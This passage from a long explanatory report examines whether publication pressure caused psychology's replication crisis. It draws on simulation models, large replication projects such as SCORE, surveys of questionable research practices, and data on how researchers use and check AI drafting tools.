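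In Tiokhin and Derex's guessing game, students with a rival uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles per grid and were about 7 percentage points less accurate. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could have beaten the rival by working faster, but Tiokhin and Derex found no sign that they did. A guessing game is very different from a psychology lab, but it shows people responding to the incentive, which a simulation cannot do. Kellogg Insight (2025), a magazine of Northwestern University's business school, reports a similar pattern among laboratories racing to work out protein structures.

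*What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, written by a member of the team behind the 2021 model, reports that one reviewer complained the main results were "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". It adds that no reviewer checked the code, so the researchers paid an outside party to do it. The complaint applies to most of these models. If larger samples take longer and only speed is rewarded, samples will shrink, and simulation mainly confirms that the reasoning is consistent. However, the effect of rewarding negative results surprised the team.

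### Negative results, better review and lotteries

In the priority model, publishing negative results made the decline worse, even though it looks like an obvious remedy if journals' preference for positive results is the cause. A tiny study that finds nothing takes little effort, and when journals value it as much as a large one, researchers run more tiny studies.

Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019), in *Open science and modified funding lotteries*, extended the 2016 model so that labs need grants and each study costs one unit of money. Labs inherit only their false-positive rate, which starts at 5%, and power stays at 0.8. Unless funders also rewarded rigour, publishing negative results helped only when journals accepted them nearly as readily as positive ones. If 10% of hypotheses are true, a careful lab with a 5% false-positive rate gets positive results in 12.5% of its studies,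 while a careless lab with a 100% rate gets them in 98%. If journals publish half of all negative results, the careful lab can publish 56% of its studies and the careless one can still publish 99%.

The two models give different results because only the priority model lets a lab save time by running smaller studies. In the funding model, every study costs the same, so labs gain nothing by making them smaller. The priority model is more realistic on this point, which suggests that journals should publish negative results only from studies large enough to be informative.

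Better peer review had a similar limit in a model by Smaldino and colleagues, where reviewers blocked wrong results with some probability. Without other reforms, it reduced false findings only when reviewers were nearly perfect. Even then, the published literature improved more than the labs did. Reviewers stopped many bad papers, but the labs that submitted the most still published the most, and other labs inherited their methods.

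For funding, the team compared several rules:

- Giving grants to the labs with the most papers led to a runaway increase in false findings.
- Giving them out at random slowed the decline but ended in much the same place.
- Giving them to the labs with the lowest false-positive rates kept false findings rare, except when single grants were so large that early luck mattered more.
- A modified lottery, which drew at random among labs that met a minimum standard, also worked well. In many cases, excluding only labs with false-positive rates of 30% or more cut the share of false findings by 60%.

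The modified lottery worked better because of its minimum standard, since allocating grants purely at random did little. Reserving about a fifth of grants for the most rigorous labs and distributing the rest at random also helped. However, the funder in this model knows every lab's false-positive rate. Real funders have to infer rigour from proposals and past papers, which Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge is notoriously difficult.

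### How realistic the assumptions are

In 2019, Smaldino and colleagues dropped the assumption that rigour reduces output, and methods in their model still got worse. Smaldino and McElreath had argued that their conclusion holds if either careless work is faster or negative results are harder to publish. Sterling's count of 97% significant results in psychology journals makes the second condition easy to accept.

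The assumption that labs inherit their methods is harder to defend. Students learn statistics from their supervisors, and Higginson and Munafò cite a survey in which early-career researchers whose mentors had taught them how to survive in the profession had higher odds of questionable behaviour. But this is only a correlation, and it concerns career advice more than the copying of methods. The timescale is also a problem. A lab in the 2016 model lasts about 100 rounds, so a million rounds is some 10,000 lab lifetimes, whereas psychology has had only a few academic generations since the Second World War. The pace of change in the model depends on how often traits change and by how much. Smaldino and McElreath chose those values for illustration, and they note that direct copying of successful colleagues would speed up the process. Still, the model supports a claim about the direction of change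 and provides little evidence of how far psychology could have declined by 2011.

The models penalize mistakes, but their important assumption is that mistakes are rarely exposed. The 2016 model's penalty for a failed replication was enormous, and the students in the guessing game lost as much for a wrong answer as they gained for a right one. Smaldino and McElreath cite an estimate that less than 1% of psychological research is ever replicated by other researchers, and Tiokhin and Derex note that researchers keep citing studies that have failed to replicate. However, researchers build on their own findings, so a false one can ruin the next project, and colleagues' esteem counts for something in hiring. Smaldino and McElreath concede that careers rarely depend only on the number of papers.

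How the models select winners may be a bigger weakness. Letting the most productive of ten labs reproduce rewards every additional paper, but hiring in psychology seems to treat publications more as a threshold. A careful researcher who clears the threshold could then survive alongside a careless one with twice as many papers. Smaldino and colleagues also tried a gentler rule, making a lab's chance of reproducing proportional to its number of papers, and got similar but slightly weaker results. That rule still rewards every extra paper, so it doesn't answer the objection.

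These models show that publication pressure could have produced the replication crisis without bad intentions. Whether it did depends on how researchers behave, and the review *Understanding of researcher behavior is required to improve data reliability* concludes that it is unclear how much such strategies affect researchers' conduct.

### When the effort saved is checking

Like a careless lab in the 2016 model, an author who submits an AI draft without checking it takes less care in order to produce more papers, but the author gains less by it. Most of the lab's extra papers came from false positives. Skipping the check only saves time, because an invented reference doesn't make a result significant or a paper more interesting to an editor. The exception is an author who uses a language model to p-hack faster, by having it try one analysis after another until a result is significant.

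The time saved by skipping checks may matter more than it once did. A day of checking adds little to a paper that takes two months to write, but it is most of the work on one that a model drafts in an afternoon.

Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models*, model how researchers might use the time AI frees up. A researcher first spends time finding out how valuable a project is, then either drops it or develops it. Development begins with work that any publishable paper requires, such as making figures and formatting references. Optional work then improves the paper, with diminishing returns. The researcher should stop improving a paper when another hour on it would add less value than an hour on the next project.

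Suppose, with invented numbers, that every project is equally valuable, discovery takes four weeks and required work takes eight. The first four weeks of optional work secure 63% of a paper's possible value, and each further four weeks secure 63% of what is left. The best plan is then to spend seven weeks on optional work, which secures 83% of the value. If AI cuts the required work to two weeks, the best plan is to spend 5.4 weeks on optional work, which secures 74%. Although AI saves the researcher six weeks of required work per paper, the researcher spends less time on improvements because the next paper can now be finished sooner. The researcher also becomes willing to publish weaker projects, which adds to the number of submissions.

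AI that speeds up the optional work instead makes papers more thorough. Duede and colleagues assume that the AI adds no errors, and they don't discuss verifying its output. But an author can usually get a paper published without opening every cited work, so checking is mostly optional work. If so, a tool that only drafts would reduce checking, while one that looks up references and reruns analyses would increase it.

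Inheritance between labs matters less for AI drafting than for statistical habits. Researchers took up language models within a few years, much too quickly for one generation of labs to replace another, so models of individual choice describe the spread of AI drafting better than evolutionary models do.

Journals could also expose invented references far more often than replication exposes false effects. Testing whether a psychological effect is real may take hundreds of participants, while anyone can look up a reference in a minute, and a journal could have software do it for every submission. Careless labs did best in the 2016 model because some of them escaped replication. An author with invented references could not count on escaping notice if journals checked every list, although a wrong number in a table would still be hard to spot without the data.

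## What replication projects found in psychology

Simulations and formal models show how a scientific literature could fill up with weak findings, but researchers have to repeat real studies to learn how weak a real literature is. Since 2011 psychologists have done this in large collaborations, which typically get materials from the original authors, fix the methods and analysis in advance, and report every result. Publication bias therefore can't distort the replications, although it may have distorted the original studies.

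### One hundred studies from 2008

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) describes how Brian Nosek's team repeated 100 psychology studies from 2008. The replicators usually tested one key result from the last experiment in an article. They chose from 158 of the 488 articles published that year in the three journals they sampled, and tended to pass over studies that needed scarce equipment or unusual participants, so the sample leans towards research that is easier to run.

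Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported a positive result. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, about 89 of the replications should have been significant. Only 35 (36%) were. The average effect also fell by half, from 0.40 to 0.20 on the scale of the correlation coefficient r, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Half of the cognitive psychology results replicated (21 of 42), but only a quarter of those in social psychology did (14 of 55). When the original p-value was below 0.001, 63% of results replicated, compared with 18% (2 of 11) when it was above 0.04. More surprising results replicated less often.

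### Many laboratories, few findings

In the Many Labs projects, many laboratories tried to replicate the same few findings. In the first, published in 2014, 36 laboratories tested 16 studies. *Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Gilbert, King and colleagues, 2016) reports that 85% of the original studies replicated when the organisers pooled the data. But *Response to Comment on “Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science”* (Anderson, Bahník and colleagues, 2016) points out that only 30% replicated in Many Labs 3, which had a similar design. In Many Labs 2, 15 of the 28 findings replicated.

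These projects tested each finding on thousands of participants, so they are good at settling whether a particular effect exists. But the organisers did not choose the findings at random, so the results give a poor estimate of the replication rate for psychology as a whole. The first project, for example, included several classic findings that few psychologists doubted.

### The largest project so far

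The current evidence comes from the SCORE programme (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA funded. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 54 journals. Some teams collected new data, and others used existing data that the original authors had not analysed. Independent reviewers, and an original author if one agreed, examined each plan beforehand.

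Of the 274 claims, 55.1% replicated, with a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original. Some papers contributed several claims, and counting each paper once lowers the figure to 49.3%. The median effect fell from r = 0.25 to r = 0.10. Squaring r gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, which fell from about 6% to 1%.

| Discipline | Papers tested | Replicated | Median r, original | Median r, replication |
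|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 36 | 47.2% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Economics | 24 | 42.5% | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Education | 13 | 63.1% | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Political science | 15 | 52.0% | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Psychology | 58 | 49.0% | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Sociology | 18 | 51.1% | 0.10 | 0.03 |

Psychology is in the middle, but the disciplines did not differ significantly (p = 0.76). Some rows have so few papers that real differences could have gone unnoticed. Psychology's 49% does not show an improvement on the 36% from 2015, because it is based on 58 papers from a wider set of journals and is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way.

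The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 criteria and got rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original effect to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with its data. By that criterion, a replication that finds a real but much smaller effect counts as a failure. The highest rate comes from pooling the original result with the replication's and requiring the combined result to be statistically significant. This criterion is generous because every original result was already positive, and publication bias may have inflated the original effect sizes.

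*Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) suggests that the verdict on any single study deserves little weight. It tested the criteria on simulated data resembling SCORE's and found that one original and one replication often contain too little information to decide. Combining each pair with methods that correct for bias in the original gave estimates much closer to the replication's effect than to the original's. Depending on the method, these estimates still ruled out a zero effect in 59.2% to 81.3% of the pairs. Many of the findings that replicated poorly thus seem to exaggerate real effects.

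### Why a failed replication may not refute the original

A real effect can fail to replicate because the original study overestimated it, as small studies with significant results did in simulations by Bakker and colleagues. If the true correlation is 0.20 and a psychologist tests 57 people, the observed correlation has to reach about 0.26 to be significant. A replication will usually find a smaller correlation, a pattern statisticians call regression to the mean.

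The exaggeration also misleads teams planning replications. A team that trusts a published correlation of 0.40 would calculate that about 65 participants give it a 92% chance of success. If the true correlation is 0.20, the chance is about 36%, the same as the success rate in 2015. The original findings were probably a mixture of false positives and real effects that had been exaggerated. If they had all been real effects of half the reported size, many of the failed replications would have had p-values not far above 0.05. Instead, their p-values were spread almost evenly up to 1, much as they would be if there were no effects to find.

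SCORE's replications were larger and had a median 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. But a sample of 545 people, the median in SCORE, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.10, so some of the effects that failed to replicate may be real but small.

Circumstances can also change. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as its subject. A team repeating it years later could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on a theory of why the effect occurred, and the theory may be wrong. In 9.7% of the SCORE papers, the replication found a significant result with an opposing pattern. If there were no effect, chance would produce a significant result in the wrong direction only about 2.5% of the time, so some of these replications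 may have been run under conditions in which the effect reverses.

Replicators also make mistakes, such as using a clumsy translation or recruiting participants who don't pay attention. Even a successful replication has limits, because a flaw in the original design will produce the same misleading result again.

### The dispute over the 2015 project

Gilbert and colleagues argued that the 2015 data were consistent with psychology being highly replicable. They said many of the replications were unfaithful to the originals. One original study had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, but the replication asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. Another had measured Americans' attitudes to African-Americans, but its replication tested Italians.

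To estimate how many failures such differences would cause, they used data from the first Many Labs project, where laboratories had tested the same effects under varying conditions. They treated each laboratory's result as an "original" and counted how often the others fell inside its confidence interval. This happened 65.5% of the time, so about 34 of the 100 replications should have failed even if every original effect was real. They also noted that the 2015 project had tried each study only once, and that Many Labs would have reported a success rate of 34% instead of 85% if it had done the same.

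The collaboration asked the original authors to endorse each replication plan. Replications with an endorsement succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 15.4% for those without one.

Anderson and colleagues, including Nosek, replied that the original authors had recommended or endorsed three of the six differences that the critics singled out, and that the Italian replication had succeeded. They read the endorsements differently, suggesting that authors who doubted their own finding may have been less willing to approve a test of it. Of the authors who had not endorsed a plan, 18 had never answered and 11 had raised concerns. The project's ratings of how closely each replication resembled its original had almost no correlation with success (0.015).

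The better argument in the reply is that if differences between laboratories add random noise, they should make effects larger about as often as smaller. In the critics' Many Labs comparison, roughly half the misses were on the high side. In the 2015 project, 83% of the replications found smaller effects than the originals, which noise can't explain. Publication bias can explain it, and so could poor replications, if changing the procedure usually weakens an effect.

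Lakens (2016), a psychologist who works on statistical methods, thought the confidence-interval measure at the centre of the dispute was probably a mistake, because nobody can know how many failures to expect by chance. Anderson and colleagues concluded that the data allowed both optimistic and pessimistic conclusions but did not yet justify either. Gilbert, King and colleagues, in *A Response to the Reply to Our Technical Comment*, welcomed the part of this conclusion that favoured their view, saying they were delighted that both sides saw no grounds for pessimism.

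The reply had also proposed a test: revising the plans that authors had not endorsed and rerunning the replications. Many Labs 5 did much the same. It took ten of the 2015 replications that had worried the original authors, improved the plans with expert reviewers, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The median effect was r = 0.05 with the new plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies. For these ten findings at least, unfaithful methods were not the main reason the replications failed.

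### Whether publication pressure explains the failures

Tyner and colleagues list the popular explanations for low replication rates, including small samples, unreported negative results and questionable research practices. They add that rewarding novel and "interesting" findings in research culture makes these problems worse. But they did not test these explanations or examine which features of the original studies were associated with successful replication. The Open Science Collaboration likewise offered publication and reporting biases as plausible explanations of its results.

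The evidence that publication favors significant results is fairly good. In 200 papers from the SCORE sample, about 90% of claims were significant, and replications that were not selected for significance found much smaller effects. However, a preference for positive results would inflate published effects even if nobody's job depended on papers. For example, a tenured professor may leave a null result unpublished because it is boring.

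Testing the role of publication pressure requires comparing researchers under more and less of it, but these projects did not record details such as whether an original author was about to come up for tenure. The closest measure is the Open Science Collaboration's index of the original team's experience and expertise, which had almost no correlation with replication success (−0.07). If insecure junior researchers had produced most of the weak findings, one might expect experienced teams' findings to replicate noticeably more often. But the index is a crude measure of pressure, because a senior professor's co-authors often include students who need jobs.

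The gap between social and cognitive psychology is more informative, because the two groups often work in the same departments under the same promotion rules, yet cognitive psychology had twice the replication rate. The collaboration attributes part of the gap to weaker original effects in social psychology, and perhaps part to the cognitive psychologists' habit of testing each person under several conditions, which gives more statistical power with fewer people. Research methods can evidently make a large difference to replication even under similar pressure. Pressure may still do more damage in a field whose methods make unreliable results easier to produce.

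The similar replication rates across SCORE's six disciplines are also weak evidence on whether pressure to publish lowers those rates. They would be similar if the same pressure weakened research in all six, but also if pressure mattered little and everyone relied on the same 0.05 threshold.

SCORE also tested whether people could predict which findings would replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that two forecasting methods were right 76% and 78% of the time. Informed readers could therefore see some of the weakness, but journals published the papers anyway. This fits the idea that editors rewarded novelty over reliability, though forecasters who had lived through the crisis knew warning signs that a reviewer in 2009 might have missed.

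### Whether psychology has improved

No project of this size has yet tested psychology papers from after 2018, so the evidence on recent work is indirect. In the largest study, *One Decade Into the Replication Crisis, How Have Psychological Results Changed?*, Bogdan (2025) collected p-values from 240,355 psychology articles published between 2004 and 2024. Bogdan calls a significant p-value "fragile" if it lies between 0.01 and 0.05. About 26% of significant results should be fragile if studies have 80% power, and nearly half if they have 50% power. A literature with many fragile p-values therefore contains either many small studies or a lot of p-hacking.

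The share of fragile results fell in every branch of psychology, and overall it dropped from 32% before the crisis to just over 26% in 2024. Samples grew over the same period. Bogdan writes in the Association for Psychological Science's *How Psychological Study Results Have Changed Since the Replication Crisis Began* that the median social psychology sample rose from 80–100 people to about 250, and that samples in other branches are 50% to 100% larger than a decade ago.

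These are real gains, but the match with 80% power is less reassuring than it looks. The count covers every p-value in an article's results section, about 17 per article, and many of the strong ones may come from routine checks rather than tests of the main claim. Fragile p-values predict replication failure only moderately well. Bogdan used them to predict the outcomes of 113 replication attempts and was right 64% of the time.

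Researchers may also have improved their samples for reasons other than conscience. Online platforms made participants cheap to recruit at about the time samples began to grow, so psychologists could run larger studies without publishing less.

Psychology results became stronger in these years even though competition for jobs doesn't seem to have eased, and in Canada new hires had more papers than before. This is evidence against the simplest reading of Smaldino and McElreath's model, which implies that pressure to publish inevitably lowers standards. A better explanation is that the effect of pressure depends on what journals and colleagues will accept. Bogdan found that prestigious journals used to publish weaker results than other journals and now publish stronger ones. Among recent articles, those with under 10% fragile p-values received 22% more citations than those with over 60%.

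Universities fit this pattern less closely. Researchers at the highest-ranked ones still publish somewhat more fragile results than researchers elsewhere, and the gap has hardly changed since the crisis began. About two thirds of the gap is associated with their choice of topics, such as clinical and biological research, where each participant is expensive. The remaining third could reflect stronger competition, which Bogdan did not measure.

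The papers SCORE tested showed no significant trend in replication by year of publication, but most of them came out before larger samples could have had much effect. The Center for Open Science thinks that reforms since then may have raised replication rates.

Recent papers have stronger statistics, but they are still not easy to verify. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) describes how independent teams re-analysed the data behind 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. The teams could fully reproduce the results of 58% of the articles when they started from the original researchers' final data set. That fell to 28% when they started from the raw data, mostly because they could not reconstruct how the researchers had cleaned the data and decided whom to exclude.

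## What researchers report about pressure, methods and AI use

The replication projects tested findings but recorded little about the researchers who produced them. Surveys can supply some of this information, because researchers know what they left out of their papers and how much pressure they feel. However, their answers depend on memory and honesty, and changing the questions has changed the results a great deal.

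### What psychologists admitted

In 2012 Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec published a much-cited survey of questionable research practices in psychology. They emailed 5,964 academic psychologists at major US universities and got 2,155 responses (36%), although a third of those who started did not finish. The anonymous survey asked whether they had ever engaged in each of ten practices.

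People tend to deny things they are ashamed of, so John and colleagues promised one group a donation to a charity of each respondent's choice, and said it would be larger if the answers were more honest. They scored honesty with Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, a formula that uses respondents' own answers and their guesses about how others will answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. People who have dropped a failed study usually think that doing so is more common than others guess, so they expect "yes" to be more common than predicted and do best by admitting it. Respondents got a link to an article about the formula but never saw the formula itself, so the incentive could work only if they believed the promise.

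| Practice | Admitted without the incentive | Admitted with the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting all of a study's outcome measures | 63.4% | 66.5% |
| Deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance | 55.9% | 58.0% |
| Reporting only the studies that "worked" | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Deciding whether to exclude data after seeing the effect of doing so | 38.2% | 43.4% |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7% | 27.4% |
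| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| Rounding down a p-value, such as 0.054 to below 0.05 | 22.0% | 23.3% |
| Stopping early because the desired result had appeared | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Claiming without being sure that demographic variables make no difference | 3.0% | 4.5% |
| Falsifying data | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Simmons and colleagues had simulated several of these practices the year before, and the survey is evidence that real psychologists used them. Of those who finished the survey with the incentive, 94% admitted to at least one practice. The incentive barely changed the answers about common practices, but had more effect on the answers about some that people found harder to defend.

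Respondents who admitted to a practice usually thought it had been defensible in their own case. When John and colleagues later asked some of the same psychologists to rate the practices in general, their ratings were much closer to indefensible. Simmons and colleagues had admitted to persuading themselves in a similar way.

Social psychologists admitted to an average of 40% of the practices and cognitive psychologists to 37%. This gap is small compared with the twofold difference in their fields' replication rates. Either one group used the practices more often, which a question about whether they had ever used them can't detect, or most of the difference in replication has other causes.

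### How often is "ever"?

Fiedler and Schwarz (2015), in *Questionable Research Practices Revisited*, objected that the survey counted people and then drew conclusions about research. Nearly everyone has told a lie, but that doesn't mean most statements are lies. The number that matters for the literature is

share of findings affected = share of researchers who ever did it × share of their findings in which they did it

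Fiedler and Schwarz asked 1,138 members of the German Psychological Society, about 35% of its membership, whether they had ever used each of ten research practices, and how often. 47% said they had at least once claimed to have predicted an unexpected result, and an estimated 10% of findings were affected. For rounding down a p-value, the figures were 22% of members and an estimated 3.9% of findings. Across the ten practices, the share of people who had ever used a practice was about five times the share of findings it affected.

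John and colleagues had some evidence of this. They gave 133 people at a conference a list of 25 practices, and let some of them answer "never", "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently". Of the admissions on this scale, 64% were "once or twice" and only 10% "frequently". But people given the scale also admitted to more practices, six on average, compared with fewer than four for people given a yes-or-no question. Apparently, some people who have done something once or twice answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. The 2012 percentages may therefore understate how many people have used these practices, even though they are far too high to be read as the share of findings affected.

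In *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, Schneider, Allum and colleagues (2024) studied 3,402 researchers in Denmark and 1,307 in Britain, the United States, Croatia and Austria. They similarly found that many had used questionable research practices, but few had used them systematically.

Fiedler and Schwarz also thought many of the questions were ambiguous. A careful researcher who runs dozens of secondary checks can't print them all, and would have to admit to not reporting every measure. Fiedler and Schwarz therefore reworded seven of the ten questions, for example to ask only about measures "relevant for a finding". This removes some innocent admissions, but probably some guilty ones too, because a psychologist who drops a measure that showed nothing can easily decide afterwards that it was never relevant. The reworded question about collecting more data described doing so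 to make a result significant, which few people like to admit. When Agnoli and colleagues repeated the American survey with Italian psychologists in 2017, 47.9% admitted to leaving out measures, so the high rate was not unique to the United States.

Fiedler and Schwarz are right to count findings rather than researchers, and their lower figures are the better guide to how much of the literature each practice affected, but they are still not reassuring. If eight practices each affected 6% of findings, independently of one another, 39% of findings would involve at least one. The practices probably overlap more than that, because John and colleagues found that people who admit to rare practices have usually used the common ones as well, and this would lower the total. People probably also underestimate how often they have done something embarrassing, which would raise it.

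The figures for outright fraud are less reliable. John and colleagues also asked respondents what share of psychologists had used each practice and how many of those would admit it. They combined these guesses with the admissions to estimate that 9% had falsified data, about five times the share who admitted it even with the incentive. To test such guesses, Fiedler and Schwarz asked 35 graduate students in the Netherlands what share of all hypothesis tests involved each practice, which should be much smaller than the share of people who had ever used it. But the students' answers almost matched the American admission rates. People seem to answer such questions with a vague impression of how common a practice is, whichever share they are asked to estimate.

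### Pressure compared with other explanations

John and colleagues mentioned publication pressure as a reason researchers might misjudge their own conduct, but did not measure it. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022) measured it in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*. For the Dutch National Survey on Research Integrity, they invited researchers of every rank and discipline at the country's 15 universities and 7 university medical centres. A market research company sent 63,778 emails, and 6,813 people completed the survey. Only eight institutions supplied staff addresses, so the team could calculate a response rate only for those eight, where it was 21%.

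The survey asked about 11 questionable practices over the previous three years, on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Gopalakrishna and colleagues counted a score of 5 or more as frequent. They found that 51.3% of respondents frequently engaged in at least one practice, and the rate in the social and behavioural sciences was 50.2%. The most common were not submitting valid negative studies (17.5%), saying too little about a study's flaws (17.0%) and supervising junior colleagues poorly (15.0%). Respondents also reported frequently citing selectively to support their findings (14.0%), but only 0.6% frequently referenced sources improperly.

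This list differs a good deal from the American one. It includes poor supervision and untidy notes, which are bad for science but don't turn a null result into a significant one. The Dutch 51% is therefore not an estimate of how many researchers p-hack.

The survey asked about fabrication and falsification using randomised response, a technique that uses chance to conceal whether any one person's answer is true. In a simple version, the respondent privately rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1, says "no" on a 6, and answers truthfully otherwise, so a "yes" doesn't incriminate anyone. About one sixth of respondents will say "yes" because of the die, so if 20% say it, the true rate is (0.20 − 1/6) ÷ (4/6), or 5%. The Dutch estimates were 4.3% for fabrication, 4.2% for falsification and 8.3% for at least one of the two. When Daniele Fanelli pooled earlier surveys in 2009, about 2% of scientists admitted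 to such misconduct. Better protection for respondents may explain part of the difference, though the randomisation also makes the estimates less precise.

Gopalakrishna and colleagues then put ten possible explanations into one statistical model, along with discipline, rank, gender and other background characteristics. The table gives odds ratios for people one standard deviation higher on each scale. A ratio above 1 means higher odds, and an interval that includes 1 is compatible with no link.

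| Scale | At least one frequent questionable practice | Fabrication or falsification |
|---|---|---|
| Publication pressure | 1.22 (1.14–1.30) | 1.09 (0.75–1.59) |
| Work pressure | 1.04 (0.98–1.11) | 0.93 (0.67–1.31) |
| Competitiveness of the field | 1.04 (0.98–1.12) | 1.13 (0.79–1.62) |
| Funding pressure | 1.01 (0.94–1.08) | 1.06 (0.74–1.54) |
| Own belief in scientific norms | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.79 (0.63–1.00) |
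| Colleagues' perceived adherence to norms | 0.91 (0.86–0.97) | 1.20 (0.85–1.65) |
| Fairness of the institution | 0.91 (0.85–0.98) | 0.96 (0.67–1.38) |
| Expecting reviewers to detect bad practice | 0.99 (0.93–1.06) | 0.63 (0.44–0.88) |

Of all the scales, publication pressure had the strongest link with frequent questionable practices, but the link was modest. The odds ratio was 1.22 per standard deviation of pressure, so if 51% of researchers under average pressure frequently engaged in at least one practice, about 56% of those one standard deviation above average would. Women had lower odds than men (odds ratio 0.77), a somewhat larger difference than the one for pressure. On the average score for all 11 practices, which runs from 1 to 7, one standard deviation more pressure was associated with an increase of 0.10 points.

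Pressure had no clear link with fabrication or falsification, but the interval is wide enough to include a moderate one. Mentoring, including advice on how to survive in the profession, also had no clear link with frequent questionable practices. This is slightly at odds with models in which students inherit bad habits from their mentors.

The model may understate the total effect of pressure. If pressure weakens people's belief in norms or makes their colleagues behave worse, comparing people with equal scores on those scales leaves out part of pressure's effect. Publication pressure also overlaps with funding pressure and competitiveness, so 1.22 reflects only the part of publication pressure that the other scales don't share.

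### Feeling pressure and being under it

Gopalakrishna and colleagues write that publication pressure "appears to lead to" more questionable practices, and they recommend curbing the "publish or perish" system. Their survey was taken at one time, so it can't establish that pressure causes these practices. Its scale measures how much pressure people feel, which may differ greatly between two researchers on identical contracts.

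A stressed or self-critical person may rate both the pressure and their own failings more harshly. Someone whose last three studies found nothing may feel desperate for a paper and also have left those studies unsubmitted, so bad luck would produce both answers. And a researcher who knows that a paper was careless can easily blame the pressure to publish. All of these would make the two scales correlate even if changing the promotion rules changed nobody's conduct.

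Comparisons between groups in the same survey give less support for a link between pressure and questionable practices than comparisons between individuals do. Researchers in the arts and humanities reported the most publication pressure (4.1 out of 7) but had the lowest rate of frequent questionable practices, at 42%. Those in the life and medical sciences reported the least pressure (3.8) and had the highest rate, at 55%. Part of this difference arises because many of the practices don't apply to fields such as history. Pressure and questionable practices didn't match closely across academic ranks either. Postdocs and assistant professors felt the most pressure, while doctoral candidates and other junior researchers had higher odds of frequent questionable practices after the model adjusted for their other answers. Inexperience and poor supervision could explain those higher odds even if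 pressure played no part.

Low response rates can also bias the results. If researchers who had cut corners avoided the survey, its percentages are too low. If people worried about research integrity were more likely to answer, the percentages could be too high or too low. Low response usually distorts a link between two answers less than it distorts a percentage, but the link would still be exaggerated if people who both resented the pressure and had cut corners were especially likely to take part.

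The Dutch survey is evidence that researchers who feel more pressure report more questionable practices. If pressure contributes to those practices, the size of the association would make it one contributor among several, so the survey is weak support for calling pressure the main cause.

### How many researchers use AI

Surveys of AI use disagree, partly because adoption has moved quickly. Elsevier, the academic publisher, surveyed about 3,200 researchers worldwide in 2025 and found that 58% used AI tools in their work. Aiken (2026) gives the previous year's figure as 37%, while *Elsevier reports*, an article in Eindhoven University of Technology's news site Cursor, gives it as 34%. In a poll by Nature, 25% of respondents used AI tools every day and 34% never did. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) found in *AI in Science*, a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, that nearly half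 of the scientists they surveyed used AI daily and 7% used it rarely or never.

Part of that contrast comes from how the studies recruited participants. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the 637 scientists in the Google study came from online panels, where frequent AI users may be overrepresented. Chugunova and colleagues avoided this by inviting every employee of the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two large German research organisations. According to *Who Uses Artificial Intelligence in Research*, a summary of their article, the 6,215 researchers who completed the survey were broadly representative of the two organisations. But they answered in June 2024, before a model could turn a data file into a finished article.

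Researchers also use AI for many tasks other than drafting papers. In Elsevier's survey, 61% used AI mainly to find recent research, 51% to collect and summarise literature and 41% to prepare grant applications, and researchers preferred to do the more creative work themselves. *Science at the Frontier*, an OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's messages, but "writing" covers everything from correcting a sentence to producing a manuscript. The 58% is therefore closer to an upper limit on the share of researchers who drafted papers with AI in 2025 than an estimate of it.

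Surveys may undercount undisclosed AI use, because researchers who hid it from a journal have reason to hide it from a survey too. Comparing authors' declarations with AI text detected in their submissions is a better approach.

### How much they check

Many researchers know that AI output can be wrong. Futurism's *The More Scientists Work With AI, the Less They Trust It* reports that the share concerned about hallucinations (false statements made up by a model) rose from 51% in 2024 to 64% in 2025, while AI use in the same survey rose from 45% to 62%. However, only 27% of the researchers in Elsevier's survey thought they had adequate training in AI tools.

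Codreanu and colleagues report that, among scientists who said AI saved them time, 89% spent more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spent more than a quarter. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) puts the average saving at just under seven hours a week for those with a net gain. For someone who saves seven hours, a tenth is 42 minutes and a quarter is 105 minutes.

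These numbers suggest that scientists don't simply accept whatever a model produces. They don't show that the checking is adequate, because that depends on how much there was to check. For a draft with 60 references, confirming that they all exist would take an hour at a minute each. Reading enough of each one to see whether it supports the sentence citing it would take ten hours at ten minutes each. A scientist could easily spend a quarter of the saved time confirming that the references exist, without ever starting to check whether they support the text.

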